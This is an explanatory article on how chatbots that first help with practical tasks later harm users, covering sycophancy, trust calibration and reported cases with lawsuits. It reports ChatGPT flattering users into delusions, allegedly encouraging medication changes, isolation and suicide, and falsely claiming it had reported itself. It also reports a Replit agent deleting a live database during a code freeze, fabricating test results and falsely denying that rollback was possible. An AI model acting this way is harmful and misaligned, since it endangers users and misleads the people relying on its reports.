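# When helpful chatbots harm their users: perceived usefulness, actual outcomes, and what the data can show

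## What does it mean for a useful assistant to harm its user?

*They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling*, The Star's reprint of a New York Times report, describes Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant who started using ChatGPT in 2024 for financial spreadsheets and legal advice and called it a "helpful, timesaving tool". In May 2025 he began asking it about the theory that the world is a computer simulation, and by his account it then distorted his sense of reality and almost killed him.

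Chatbots of this kind run on large language models, programs that learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and answer in ordinary language. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 count of more than 700 million weekly ChatGPT users. Most of their messages asked for information or practical guidance, and 30% concerned paid work. Other people besides Torres have reported serious harm from a product that had served them well. His early satisfaction may have been entirely justified. This makes such cases awkward, because the usual way to find out whether a product is good for people is to ask them whether they like it.

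### What users think and what happens to them

*Perceived usefulness* is the user's own judgement that the assistant helps, as reported in a rating, survey or interview. The term comes from Davis's Technology Acceptance Model, a theory of why people take up new tools, where it means a person's belief that a system will improve their performance. Pitts and Motamedi (2026), in *What Drives Students' Use of AI Chatbots?*, surveyed 229 students using an extended version of the model. Perceived usefulness was the strongest direct predictor of whether a student intended to use chatbots for learning, followed by enjoyment, while trust was only indirectly associated with intention. A survey of intentions can't show that the belief causes the use, but the result is consistent with people returning to tools they think work, even though they can be wrong about whether those tools work.

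An *outcome* is what happened to the user. Researchers measure outcomes such as time taken, test scores, health, money and relationships separately from the user's opinion of the assistant.

A *reversal* is a case in which a user first finds an assistant useful and is later harmed by using it, whether or not they recognise the harm. A user is harmed if they end up worse off in some respect than they would have been without the assistant, and disappointment alone doesn't count. The harm need not outweigh the earlier benefit. For example, a user suffers a reversal if a chatbot saves them two hundred hours of bookkeeping and then encourages them into a ruinous investment.

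People can disagree about what counts as "worse off". In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. On this view, losing a skill is often harmless. A navigator who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less empowered. A teacher would probably count more skill loss as harm, because a course is meant to teach students to do things unaided.

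Sharma and colleagues also distinguish the potential for harm from actual harm. A doctor controls a patient's prescriptions and shapes how the patient understands the illness, so the doctor could always harm the patient, but whether that happens depends on how the doctor uses that power.

### Three situations

If Torres's account is right, the chatbot did help him with spreadsheets, and the harm came from later conversations about simulation theory. Those conversations don't make the earlier spreadsheets wrong. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, tells a similar story in an NPR report that Michigan Public (2026) carried. For a couple of years he asked ChatGPT everyday questions, such as whether his dog would die from eating shepherd's pie. In May 2025 a question about pi grew into a discussion of mathematics and reality, and the chatbot soon told him he was creating a new framework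 of thought.

Not everyone accepts the causal claims in these accounts. In a post on the Times report, the technology blogger John Gruber (2025) saw plenty of evidence that ChatGPT's answers fed Torres's paranoia and delusions, but none that they caused them. He thought the report's opening sentence didn't stand up "one iota". Feeding a delusion can also do harm, so his objection doesn't rule out that ChatGPT harmed Torres, but it is a good reason to keep the words "by his account".

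An assistant can also give real help with a single task until one serious failure harms the user. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, describes how the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. Similarly, an accountant might check forty of a chatbot's formulas, find them all correct, and then file a tax return using a forty-first without checking it, and that one is wrong. The chatbot's formulas can be excellent on average, but knowing the average would not help the accountant.

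An assistant can also harm users by helping less than it seems to. A student may find the chatbot's explanations clear but be unable to solve the problem alone. A programmer may feel faster with the assistant but finish later than they would have without it. This can happen without the assistant getting worse or making a mistake in any single conversation. The harm appears later, when the student takes an exam or the programmer misses a deadline.

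*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that researchers had set up either to affirm them or not to. People who got the affirming version rated its replies about 9% higher in quality and trusted it more. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Whether this made them worse off depends on who was right in each conflict, which nobody could establish from one person's account. People also may not act on the intentions they state. Still, a developer who looked only at the quality ratings would have picked the affirming version.

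### What a satisfaction score leaves out

Suppose that two assistants, A and B, have 100 users each, and that someone could find out for every user both whether they think the assistant helped and whether it did. Here are some invented numbers:

| | It helped | It did not help | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User thinks it helped | A: 70, B: 40 | A: 10, B: 40 | A: 80, B: 80 |
| User thinks it did not help | A: 5, B: 5 | A: 15, B: 15 | A: 20, B: 20 |
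| Total | A: 75, B: 45 | A: 25, B: 55 | A: 100, B: 100 |

A satisfaction survey provides only the figures in the right-hand column. A and B score the same there, with 80 satisfied users each, although A helped 75 people and B only 45.

Let *s* be the share of users who think the assistant helped them, *p* the share of those users whom it did help, and *q* the share of the remaining users whom it helped. The share of all users whom it helped is then *sp* + (1 − *s*)*q*. The survey measures only *s*. If *s* is 0.8 and nothing is known about *p* and *q*, the share helped could be anywhere from 0 to 1. A bigger survey would estimate *s* more precisely but would give no information about *p* or *q*.

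Real data are messier than the table. "It did not help" combines people who were unaffected with people who were harmed. The table also shows only one moment, while a reversal takes time. If Torres had given a thumbs-up for help with a spreadsheet in 2024, the rating would have accurately recorded that day's help, and it would still count as a success in the data.

### Trust that matches reliability

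People tend to act on advice they trust, so whether a bad answer leads to a bad outcome depends largely on trust. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will further one's goals when the result is uncertain and one has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, and the two don't always occur together. For example, an operator may trust an automatic system but have no time to switch it on.

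*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches what the system can reliably do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds this level. Lee and See call trust below it "distrust", while *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), which applies the scheme to language models and the falsehoods they generate, calls it "undertrust".

The most useful part of the scheme for chatbots may be what Lee and See call functional specificity, the degree to which a person's trust distinguishes between a system's functions. A chatbot gives its user few cues for making that distinction, because a spreadsheet formula, a reading of a contract and an opinion on whether the universe is a simulation all appear in the same window in the same fluent prose. Trust that was well calibrated for the formula becomes overtrust when the user extends it to the opinion, and the user may not notice having moved from one function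 to the other.

Losing trust in a tool is different from being harmed by it. Lee and See mention paper mills where some operators distrusted automated controllers and rejected them, and so missed out on their benefits. A ChatGPT user who catches a wrong formula, fixes it and cancels the subscription has also lost trust, but perhaps only ten minutes of time. For reversals, the worrying case is when people are harmed but trust the assistant as much as ever.

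The experiments by Jones and colleagues come close to this. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, of which a trial group had got only 47% right. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, the consistently correct model persuaded them 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21%. When they weren't told the right answer, the consistently wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the consistently correct one 38%. The researchers treat those two as equally persuasive.

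Two-option quiz questions differ greatly from questions about a tax return or a marriage, and the researchers picked questions on which people do badly. But many questions people ask chatbots are also hard to check, and people often learn the right answer late or never.

People in these experiments tended to rely on the assistant heavily from the earliest conversations, and to rely on it less only when they saw evidence of mistakes. Months of good spreadsheets may therefore maintain trust more than build it, which complicates the idea that an assistant wins trust with small favours and only then leads the user astray.

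*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that calibrated trust and appropriate reliance are different ideas, but researchers measure them in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often people follow the AI's predictions. This count can't distinguish users who believe the advice from users who follow it because they are in a hurry.

### How developers build an assistant

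Developers first train a model on a very large body of text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company then trains ChatGPT. It fine-tunes the model on ideal replies written by people or existing models, then uses reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model writes replies to a prompt, OpenAI scores them against a set of reward signals, and an update makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals cover whether replies are correct, helpful, safe and in line with OpenAI's published rules for its models, and whether users like them.

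The scores often come from a preference model, a second model trained on people's choices to predict which reply they would prefer. Sharma and colleagues note that developers now also train on other material, including synthetic data they generate from written specifications, but that human feedback is still central. They add that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences. People choose a reply before they see the consequences of following it, so training on their choices can reward replies that later do harm.

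*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user in ways that reduce accuracy or harm the user's interests. The hardest part is judging whether a reply does such damage, because a kind reply and a sycophantic one can look much alike. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a reply is sycophantic only if three conditions hold: the user gives a cue, such as a belief or a self-image; the model shifts towards it; and the shift makes the reply less grounded in truth and evidence, for example by leaving out a needed correction or relevant alternatives. Suppose a user announces a plan to quit work and sell candles. A reply that shares the excitement and asks about savings is not sycophantic, but one that calls the plan brilliant and leaves out the costs is, even if every sentence in it is defensible. The third condition still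 needs human judgement, and the proposal rests so far on a pilot of 48 items.

A model can tell users what they hope to hear even while contradicting what they say. Cheng and colleagues give the example of someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" and is told that their actions make sense. The researchers call this social sycophancy, and it is common. In the version of their paper published in Science, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. According to the Times passage that Gruber quotes, Torres did not know that ChatGPT had any such tendency.

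The tendency to agree can grow stronger in a long conversation because a model bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If it agreed in the fifth exchange that a coincidence looked suspicious, that agreement is part of the input for its reply in the fiftieth.

Memory extends this from one chat to the next, so opening a new chat is not always a fresh start. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* distinguishes "saved memories", which users have asked ChatGPT to keep, from "chat history", which it draws from past chats by itself. Since April 2025 ChatGPT has been able to use all of a user's past conversations, though free accounts have a lighter version. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT’s improved memory makes it feel way more personal* reported that a January 2026 update made ChatGPT better at finding particular details in old chats and added links to the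 chats it had used. Users can switch memory off or correct it, but OpenAI explains on its help page that telling ChatGPT not to mention something again leaves the original source in place. OpenAI reports having seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence of a broad effect.

Four kinds of evidence bear on reversals. Experiments can measure both outcomes and opinions, but usually over a short period. Ratings record huge numbers of opinions. In monitoring, a developer uses software to sort real conversations by what happens in them. This captures what people type to the chatbot, but Sharma and colleagues warn that someone who acts on its guidance and regrets it may never go back to say so. Reports from users, families and clinicians describe what happened afterwards, but they don't count the people who used the same product and were fine.

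## What happened to people who began with practical tasks?

The fullest accounts of reversals come from a few people whose stories reached a newspaper or a court, and outsiders can check some of these accounts much more fully than others. Some rest on a complete chat log, others on an interview or a *complaint*, the document that opens a lawsuit. A complaint gives one side's allegations, and the lawyers who write it choose which messages to quote. These accounts show what people asked for, what they got back and who realised that something had gone wrong, but they don't settle whether a chatbot caused what followed.

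### Eugene Torres

When Torres moved from spreadsheets to simulation theory in May 2025, he thought of ChatGPT as a powerful search engine that knew more than any human could because it had access to a vast digital library, according to the New York Times passage that Gruber quotes. That belief does little harm when the question is about a spreadsheet, but it is a poor reason to trust ChatGPT's answers about whether the world is real, because no library can settle that question.

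*AI: The psychodramas and the traumas*, a forum post that reproduces more of the Times text, includes a mild early reply in which ChatGPT told Torres that many people privately feel that reality is somehow scripted or staged. That isn't obviously wrong as an answer to a philosophical question. Other replies were about Torres himself. According to Ha's (2025) summary for the technology site TechCrunch, *Spiraling with ChatGPT*, the chatbot told him he was one of the "Breakers", souls planted in false systems to wake them from within. It reportedly also encouraged him to give up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, take more ketamine, and cut off his family and friends, which Ha writes that he did.

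The advice about drugs makes the case more serious and harder to interpret. Torres was evidently taking medication for anxiety and sleep before the conversation moved away from practical tasks, and he was already using ketamine. Suddenly stopping sedatives or taking more ketamine can disturb a person's thinking. If the account is right, part of his crisis may have come from following the chatbot's advice, as well as from believing what it told him about the universe.

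Torres raised simulation theory in May and the Times published its report on 13 June, so the episode had lasted about six weeks at most by then. Retellings have exaggerated its length, with Tom's Hardware describing a "months-long" descent.

The case came to light because Torres, who by then blamed the chatbot, described it to the Times reporter Kashmir Hill. The replies Hill quotes are good evidence of what the chatbot wrote. The evidence for what Torres did about his pills and his friends seems to be mainly his own account. The same is true of his earlier spreadsheet work with the chatbot, though nobody has given a reason to doubt that the spreadsheets were useful.

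### Allan Brooks

Much more of Brooks's story can be checked, because he has let journalists and a former OpenAI safety researcher read his chat log. The longest account is Milton's *Man vs. Machine* (2026), an article in the magazine Toronto Life.

Brooks lives in Cobourg, Ontario, and used ChatGPT to write emails, find recipes and help with his job recruiting for construction companies. He also used it to work through his feelings after his marriage broke up in 2022, and Milton puts this before his use of it at work. Tech Justice Law, the advocacy group that represents him, describes a "productivity tool" that became "a manipulation machine". Milton's account complicates that description, because some of Brooks's trust in ChatGPT probably came from conversations that had nothing to do with productivity.

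The change took one evening, 6 May 2025. After watching a video about pi with his eight-year-old son, Brooks asked ChatGPT what mathematicians are really finding when they find more digits. He remarked that mathematics seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this incredibly insightful. Within 36 messages of his first question, it told him he had put into words what some of the most advanced thinkers in physics were only beginning to whisper. When Brooks asked whether he sounded delusional, ChatGPT said he didn't and suggested he write a manifesto. When he pointed out that he hadn't finished high school, it responded with the example of Leonardo da Vinci.

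Brooks sent screenshots to four old friends, who were enthusiastic but couldn't judge the mathematics. Over the next two days, the chatbot, which he had named Lawrence, walked him through running computer code to test the theory. Brooks had no training in computing and didn't know what the code did. This step was probably important, because running a program feels like an experiment, and a layperson can't tell a program that solves a problem from one that only prints a message saying it has. The Times asked the mathematician Terence Tao about the theory. He was unconvinced and said that a language model asked for code to verify something will often just cheat.

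By 8 May, ChatGPT was telling Brooks that the work was worth patenting. It then claimed that the theory, which it called "chronoarithmics", had broken the encryption that protects banks and governments, and urged him to warn the authorities. On 15 May he wrote to the US National Security Agency, Canada's federal police and cryptographers across North America. One expert sent back some puzzles and then stopped replying. On 17 May ChatGPT told Brooks that at least one security agency was probably watching him, and he began scanning the line at his son's school for strangers.

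#### The people who noticed

Brooks was spending more than ten hours a day on ChatGPT, sleeping badly and hardly eating. His colleagues could tell something was going on, and he avoided their questions. His 13-year-old son had noticed how withdrawn he was. His youngest told him in tears, "I hate pi." Brooks's older brother visited, was shocked, and told him to snap out of it.

Brooks's brother was the right person to warn him and did so fairly early, but Brooks told ChatGPT about his reaction, in the same conversation the warning was meant to interrupt. ChatGPT replied with a long message that had one heading on why his brother thought this and another on why Brooks was not having delusions of grandeur. It also offered to write a toned-down version of the story for his brother. Brooks had already started playing things down in front of him, and Milton writes that by this point Brooks trusted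 the chatbot more than his brother.

Brooks had doubts all along. Chat records seen by CTV News show that he challenged the chatbot more than 50 times. On 13 May, for example, he asked whether it was stuck in some kind of role-play that existed only within their conversation, and it assured him that it wasn't. He was being careful, but he put these questions to the same model in the same flattering conversation, so its repeated reassurances were little better evidence than a single one.

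#### How the belief broke

At some point after the warning about surveillance, Brooks also sought a second opinion from Gemini, Google's chatbot. He described the theory, and Gemini replied that he would be a modern-day Einstein if it were viable. The reply didn't establish that the theory was viable, but Brooks took it back to ChatGPT, which agreed with it, and he was briefly comforted.

Brooks's belief weakened partly because no one he wrote to answered. ChatGPT had claimed to find a message from aliens in radio signals from space, and he had written about it to a famous astronomer and dozens of junior researchers. He could understand why a celebrity would ignore him, but not why all the others did.

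On 24 May he opened a new chat with Gemini. He had realised that his first prompts were leading, so he asked how likely such a framework was to be wrong if, hypothetically, someone had created it with ChatGPT. Gemini put the chance that the discovery was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". According to Futurism, it also described his scenario as a demonstration of how a language model can produce highly convincing but false narratives. He still didn't give in at once, and carried messages between the two chatbots for half an hour until ChatGPT conceded that it had all been made up.

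Gemini had gone along with him the first time, so its later help is weak evidence that it was the better chatbot. The second time, he asked neutrally, and Gemini had no three-week conversation to continue. A friend with a mathematics degree might have helped him as much in ten minutes.

ChatGPT then apologised at length and produced documents with titles such as "gaslighting log". It also told Brooks that it had reported itself to a human team at OpenAI. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who studied the chat log, knew that ChatGPT had no such function, and OpenAI confirmed this. The confession therefore contained a new falsehood. ChatGPT had switched roles from collaborator to penitent, and there's no reason to treat the rest of its confession as an explanation of what had gone wrong.

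#### How solid the account is

Brooks's ChatGPT log is more than a million words long, according to Fortune (2025), and several outlets have independently drawn on it. Adler ran OpenAI's own safety tools on one conversation of more than 200 messages. According to Milton's summary, ChatGPT agreed unwaveringly with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him as unique in 91%.

Some of the reported numbers are imprecise. The Logic, a Canadian business news site, gives the usual figure of more than 300 hours over 21 days, but 6 to 24 May is 19 days, counting both ends, and a caption in Milton's article also says 19. Three hundred hours over 19 days is almost 16 hours a day, and the man still had a job, so the total may include time when the chat was open but idle. Even half that total would be heavy use, at almost eight hours a day.

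According to the lawsuit, Brooks had no history of mental illness (Mach, 2025, *Ontario recruiter sues OpenAI*). Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist who reviewed the conversations for the Times, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. The therapist he began seeing in July did not think he was psychotic or delusional, but the episode was over by then, so the two opinions don't necessarily conflict.

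When Brooks complained to OpenAI, a support employee emailed back, calling his experience a "critical failure" in the company's safeguards. He kept his job during the episode but found it harder and harder to concentrate, and at the end of 2025 he resigned to work full time for the Human Line, a support and advocacy group for people with similar experiences. He now has a paid role and a lawsuit that both depend on his account of events, which would usually be a reason for caution, but the chat log predates both.

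### Christian Faith Madison

Madison, a 29-year-old accountant and mother from Trafford, Alabama, died by suicide on 9 June 2025. Almost everything publicly known about her use of ChatGPT comes from the wrongful death complaint her family filed against OpenAI in San Francisco a year later. The events that follow are the family's allegations.

Madison started using ChatGPT in December 2024 for help with emails and expenses, Maggie Harrison Dupré (2026) reports for Futurism. The Slovenian newspaper Slovenske novice reports in *Pretresljiva smrt 29-letnice* that she then began to talk to the chatbot about personal troubles, faith and spirituality, and that the conversations drifted further from reality. According to the same report, the chatbot gave itself a name, she grew attached to it, and it told her that she was a prophet and was not suffering from delusions. The family's lawyers also allege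 that ChatGPT isolated her and drafted religious texts for her about death and sacrifice, according to IBTimes UK.

Before her death, she had survived a suicide attempt and spent time in hospital. The family alleges that ChatGPT kept treating her experiences as part of a special mission instead of a sign that she needed help, and that it encouraged her to end her life. If the complaint is accurate, an important difference from Brooks's case is that doctors had already identified a crisis, though they may or may not have known about the chatbot.

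OpenAI did not reply to Dupré. Slovenske novice reports that the company expressed condolences, said ChatGPT is no substitute for medical or psychological care, and added that it was improving its safeguards with mental health experts. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI disputes the allegations and is defending the suit.

The case became public only in July 2026, more than a year after Madison died, when the Alabama news site AL.com reported on the suit. The complaint quotes her conversations, so her family or its lawyers must have had access to them by the time they sued. The sequence is clearer in another case. *Mother of ChatGPT Victim Sues OpenAI*, a page by the plaintiffs' law firm Social Media Victims Law Center, describes how Kristie Carrier searched her daughter Alice's devices after Alice's death and found long exchanges about suicidal thoughts from the preceding months. A relative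 who learns of both the chats and the danger this way can no longer intervene.

OECD's *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Contributed to Alabama Woman's Suicide* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, repeats the family's allegation at third hand, so it isn't independent confirmation. The entry classifies the case as one in which use of an AI system "directly led to harm", but its summary is labelled as AI-generated and draws on a news article about the complaint. The OECD adds that the entry doesn't represent its official views. The full conversations, including the ones about expenses, and OpenAI's detailed answer to them in court would be stronger evidence.

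### John Jacquez

By contrast, doctors had diagnosed Jacquez with schizoaffective disorder, which can combine psychosis with disturbances of mood, long before he used a chatbot. He is 34 and lives in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the disorder developed after a brain injury more than a decade ago. He told Futurism that after a hospital stay in 2019 he found medication and therapy that suited him, and that he was stable until 2024. He connects his next hospital stays with ChatGPT.

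During that stable period he used ChatGPT in place of a search engine, without trouble. He says this changed with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in spring 2024 and which answered him more like a friend. While working on a book about spirituality and religion, he asked it for feedback on a "mathematical cosmology" he believed he had discovered. His family objected to the theory, but ChatGPT praised it. He went into hospital in September 2024.

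He kept using the chatbot. By his account, he was already in active psychosis in April 2025, when OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's memory. Transcripts in his complaint show that within a day, it told him it was a sentient being that his cosmology had brought to life. He stopped sleeping, became aggressive towards his relatives and injured himself. His relatives involved the police, and he spent about four weeks in inpatient and intensive outpatient care. In May he told ChatGPT that he had seen a religious apparition while hospitalised and short of sleep, and it assured him that the vision was a revelation.

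His account is valuable because he can compare this crisis with earlier ones. He says that in those, he recognised that his thoughts were delusional and sought treatment before things got out of hand, but this time he didn't. One man's memory of his own psychosis is weak evidence, and he could have relapsed without any chatbot. Still, his claim that he failed to notice delusions he would previously have recognised is more specific than "ChatGPT made me ill", and a clinician with his records could examine it.

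He began to doubt in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and he noticed that the new model responded to him differently. News reports about other people made him more suspicious, and he contacted the Human Line. By then his sister and her children had moved out of the family home. He has sued OpenAI in California.

Milton reports that Tom Millar, a former correctional officer in Sudbury, Ontario, had already been diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder when he began using ChatGPT in 2024 for help with a workers' compensation dispute. He was grateful for the help. In spring 2025, ChatGPT hailed his new theory of the Big Bang. He fell out with his family, spent time in a psychiatric ward, and did not recognise the theory as nonsense until October, after his wife had left him.

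### Where the lawsuits stand

Brooks sued OpenAI on 6 November 2025, one of seven plaintiffs to do so that week. Four of the seven cases concerned people who had died by suicide. Lawyers then asked for a single judge to handle the group. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a law blog post, dates the request to 14 November and describes eight cases in it. Brooks's is very probably among them, since the seven November suits and an earlier one by the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died, add up to eight.

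In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Coordination is a procedural step that puts the cases before one judge. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, which takes the defence's point of view, stresses that coordination does not address the merits.

The first disputes will probably be more about law than about what happened to anyone. Product liability law covers products, and OpenAI has described ChatGPT in its filings as a "software based service". If the court accepts that description, much of the plaintiffs' case could fail without anyone examining the chat logs. The nearest precedent is unclear. In a suit against Character Technologies, which runs companion chatbots, a federal court allowed design defect claims to proceed. National Law Review reports that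 the court treated the chatbot as a product, but Mondaq reports that it left the question open. The parties settled before the court reached the merits.

When Milton's article appeared in March 2026, OpenAI had not filed a defence to Brooks's claims, though it told Milton that Brooks's experience was "an incredibly heartbreaking situation". Madison's family filed after the coordination order. Dupré counted more than two dozen suits of this kind by July, and Tech Justice Law announced three more on 16 October 2026. No court has yet tested the plaintiffs' central allegations at trial.

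### Jason Lemkin and the Replit agent

Practical help can also go wrong without delusions. Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a business that organises an online community and events for software entrepreneurs. In July 2025 he tried *vibe coding*, building software by describing in ordinary language what it should do. He used an agent made by the company Replit. The agent is a program that uses a language model to write code and run commands by itself.

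The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that Lemkin blogged about the experience on 12 July. He evidently liked the tool. According to a Fast Company account quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he built his web app entirely on Replit and had been working with the agent for nine days.

On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted the app's entire *production database*, the live data rather than a test copy. It held contact details of business executives. He had declared a *code freeze*, a period in which nobody may change anything. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, the agent had repeatedly been told not to make changes, and it had also reportedly produced fake data and fabricated test results.

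Lemkin then asked the agent whether he could roll back to an earlier version of the database. The agent falsely told him that this was impossible and that it had destroyed every version. In a later post, which LatestLY reproduces, he reported that the rollback had worked. The Stack, a technology news site, points out that Replit's quick-start guide described rollback as covering database changes.

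Published accounts disagree about the recovery. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that Lemkin could not roll back, which his own later post contradicts. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually, while Fast Company credits Replit with recovering it. The last two accounts may describe the same event, since Lemkin could have triggered a restore that Replit's system carried out. The reports that cover the recovery agree that the data came back, which headlines about a wiped database tend to leave out.

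SFist (2025) reports that Lemkin also shared screenshots in which the agent, asked what it had done, wrote that it had "panicked" and committed a "catastrophic failure of judgment". Many articles treated this as a confession, but it is poor evidence of why the agent ran the command, and ChatGPT's apology to Brooks has the same weakness. A language model asked to account for a disaster will produce the kind of text that people write after disasters, and this agent had just been wrong about whether a backup existed, which could easily be checked.

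Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, publicly confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases, improve its rollback system and add a planning-only mode for the agent. This is the least disputed of the cases because the company acknowledged the deletion within days.

This case is also the mildest. Lemkin lost time, had a very bad day, and wrote that he would never trust Replit again. It is debatable whether he ended up worse off than if he had never used the tool, since he still had an app and his data at the end. If the rollback had failed, this would clearly be a reversal, even though Lemkin's behaviour up to that point would have been the same.

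### Comparing the cases

| Person | First use | Turning point | Who noticed | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torres | Spreadsheets and legal advice, 2024 | Question about simulation theory, May 2025 | Torres, by the time he spoke to the Times | Interview; chatbot replies quoted in the press |
| Brooks | Emails, recipes and recruiting; also talking through a separation | Question about pi, 6 May 2025 | Sons, brother and colleagues; Brooks himself on 24 May | Chat log of over a million words; interviews; complaint |
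| Madison | Emails and expenses, December 2024 | Conversations about personal troubles and faith | A hospital treated her after an earlier attempt; her family sued after her death | Complaint that quotes chats |
| Jacquez | Replacement for a search engine | More intimate use after GPT-4o arrived in 2024 | Family first; Jacquez from August 2025 | Complaint with transcripts; interview |
| Lemkin | Building a web app, July 2025 | Agent deleted the live database, 18 July 2025 | Lemkin, almost at once | His posts and screenshots; the company's confirmation |

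In the four ChatGPT cases, the harm began after the user moved to a different kind of question and the chatbot's answers became personal. Lemkin's agent failed at the same job he had been giving it all along, so a rule such as "use it for work and not for philosophy" would not have protected him.

Several of these people asked the assistant to check its own answers. Brooks did so more than 50 times. Jacquez also asked ChatGPT for reality checks, and it kept telling him that his discoveries would survive expert scrutiny. Lemkin asked the agent whether his data was recoverable. This is natural when a tool has answered every previous question well, but in each case the answer was wrong, and an outside source, such as a neutral question in a fresh chat, a physicist or the manual, could have exposed the error.

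The cases differ most in how long people took to discover the problem. A missing database is hard to overlook, but someone whose false belief feels like a breakthrough has no such sign that anything is wrong. Relatives who noticed such a belief could not show that it was false simply by pointing to it. Jacquez said he believed ChatGPT far more than he believed his family, who were trying to get him help.

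All four ChatGPT users were in trouble in spring 2025. Brooks, Madison and Jacquez blame GPT-4o in their lawsuits, and Tom's Hardware names the same model in its account of Torres. That April, OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's memory, and released and then withdrew an update that had made the model notably more flattering. The cases may cluster because the product was unusually risky at the time. They may also cluster because, after the Times published Torres's story in June, other people recognised their own experience in it and reporters knew what to look for. Jacquez's first hospital stay of this kind came seven months before either of OpenAI's changes, so those two changes can't be the whole explanation.

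These cases can't show how common the sequence is. Journalists look for striking stories from people who are willing to talk and have the messages to prove it, and lawyers look for serious injuries. Someone who asked ChatGPT about pi, enjoyed the flattery and came to no harm will not appear in either collection. The selection also favors ordinary beginnings, because an accountant who started with a spreadsheet makes a more alarming story than someone who was already seeking spiritual revelation from a chatbot.

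The cases can't show that starting with practical tasks makes people more vulnerable. Suppose 90% of all ChatGPT users start that way. Then about 90% of those who later come to harm would have started that way too, even if the early help had nothing to do with it. To find out whether it matters, someone would have to compare people who started with practical tasks with people who started differently, or show how the early help contributed to the harm.

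## How can useful help lead to harm?

Early help could contribute to later harm in at least four ways. People who come to trust a chatbot on questions they can check may also trust it on questions they can't. They may start by using it for tasks and gradually turn to it for personal matters. The user and chatbot may then build up a false belief through their exchanges. The chatbot may also behave differently as the conversation gets longer.

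The evidence for these routes to harm is uneven. An experiment with 240 people supports the idea that trust carries over. Controlled tests show that a long delusional conversation changes how chatbots reply, though the user in those tests was role-played. Most of the evidence on drift and mutual reinforcement comes from people who chose to post about their AI relationships, or whose chat logs reached researchers because something had gone wrong. Coding agents can do harm by a separate route, though for now this is more a reasonable inference than a finding.

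### Trust that carries over

Suppose an accountant checks 50 of a chatbot's spreadsheet answers and finds that 48 are right. Suppose also that she began with a *uniform prior*, meaning she considered every level of reliability from 0% to 100% equally likely. By Bayes's rule, the chatbot's expected reliability is then (48 + 1)/(50 + 2), or about 94%, so she can reasonably expect the next formula to be right.

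She then asks the chatbot whether she can safely halve her dose of a medication. The 94% doesn't apply to this answer, because the calculation assumes that the next question is of the same kind as the fifty she checked. She has checked no answers about medication, so the same calculation gives (0 + 1)/(0 + 2), or 1/2. That figure reflects only her lack of information, not how often the chatbot gets such questions right. If she checked another thousand formulas and found them all correct, the first figure would rise to over 99%, but the second would still be 1/2.

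The chatbot's good record on spreadsheets may be slight evidence that it is reliable on medical questions, since a company that builds a chatbot well enough to handle spreadsheets has perhaps also taken some care over medical answers. The strength of that evidence depends on how closely the two kinds of reliability are correlated, and the accountant has no data on that and is unlikely to get any. She can spot a wrong formula when the totals don't add up, but the effects of a wrong dose may take weeks to appear and may look like the illness itself.

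People do seem to carry trust over in this way, but only partly. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) had 240 people work with what looked like a single AI system on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The researchers scripted the system's answers to fix its accuracy on each task. Each participant decided 30 times whether to accept the system's output or act on their own, and estimated its accuracy along the way. Each additional 10 points in a participant's estimate at the end of one task went with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next.

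At that rate, a user whose estimate of the system's accuracy had climbed from 50% to 94% on spreadsheets would begin the next task with an estimate 13 to 18 points higher than if it had stayed at 50%. Participants then corrected their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as fast as Bayes's rule prescribes, and they had feedback to correct them with, which the accountant lacks. Their beliefs about the system's accuracy were also the main predictor of whether they accepted its output, which is when a mistaken belief becomes a risk. People who knew more about AI started with higher expectations, so knowing about AI isn't an obvious protection.

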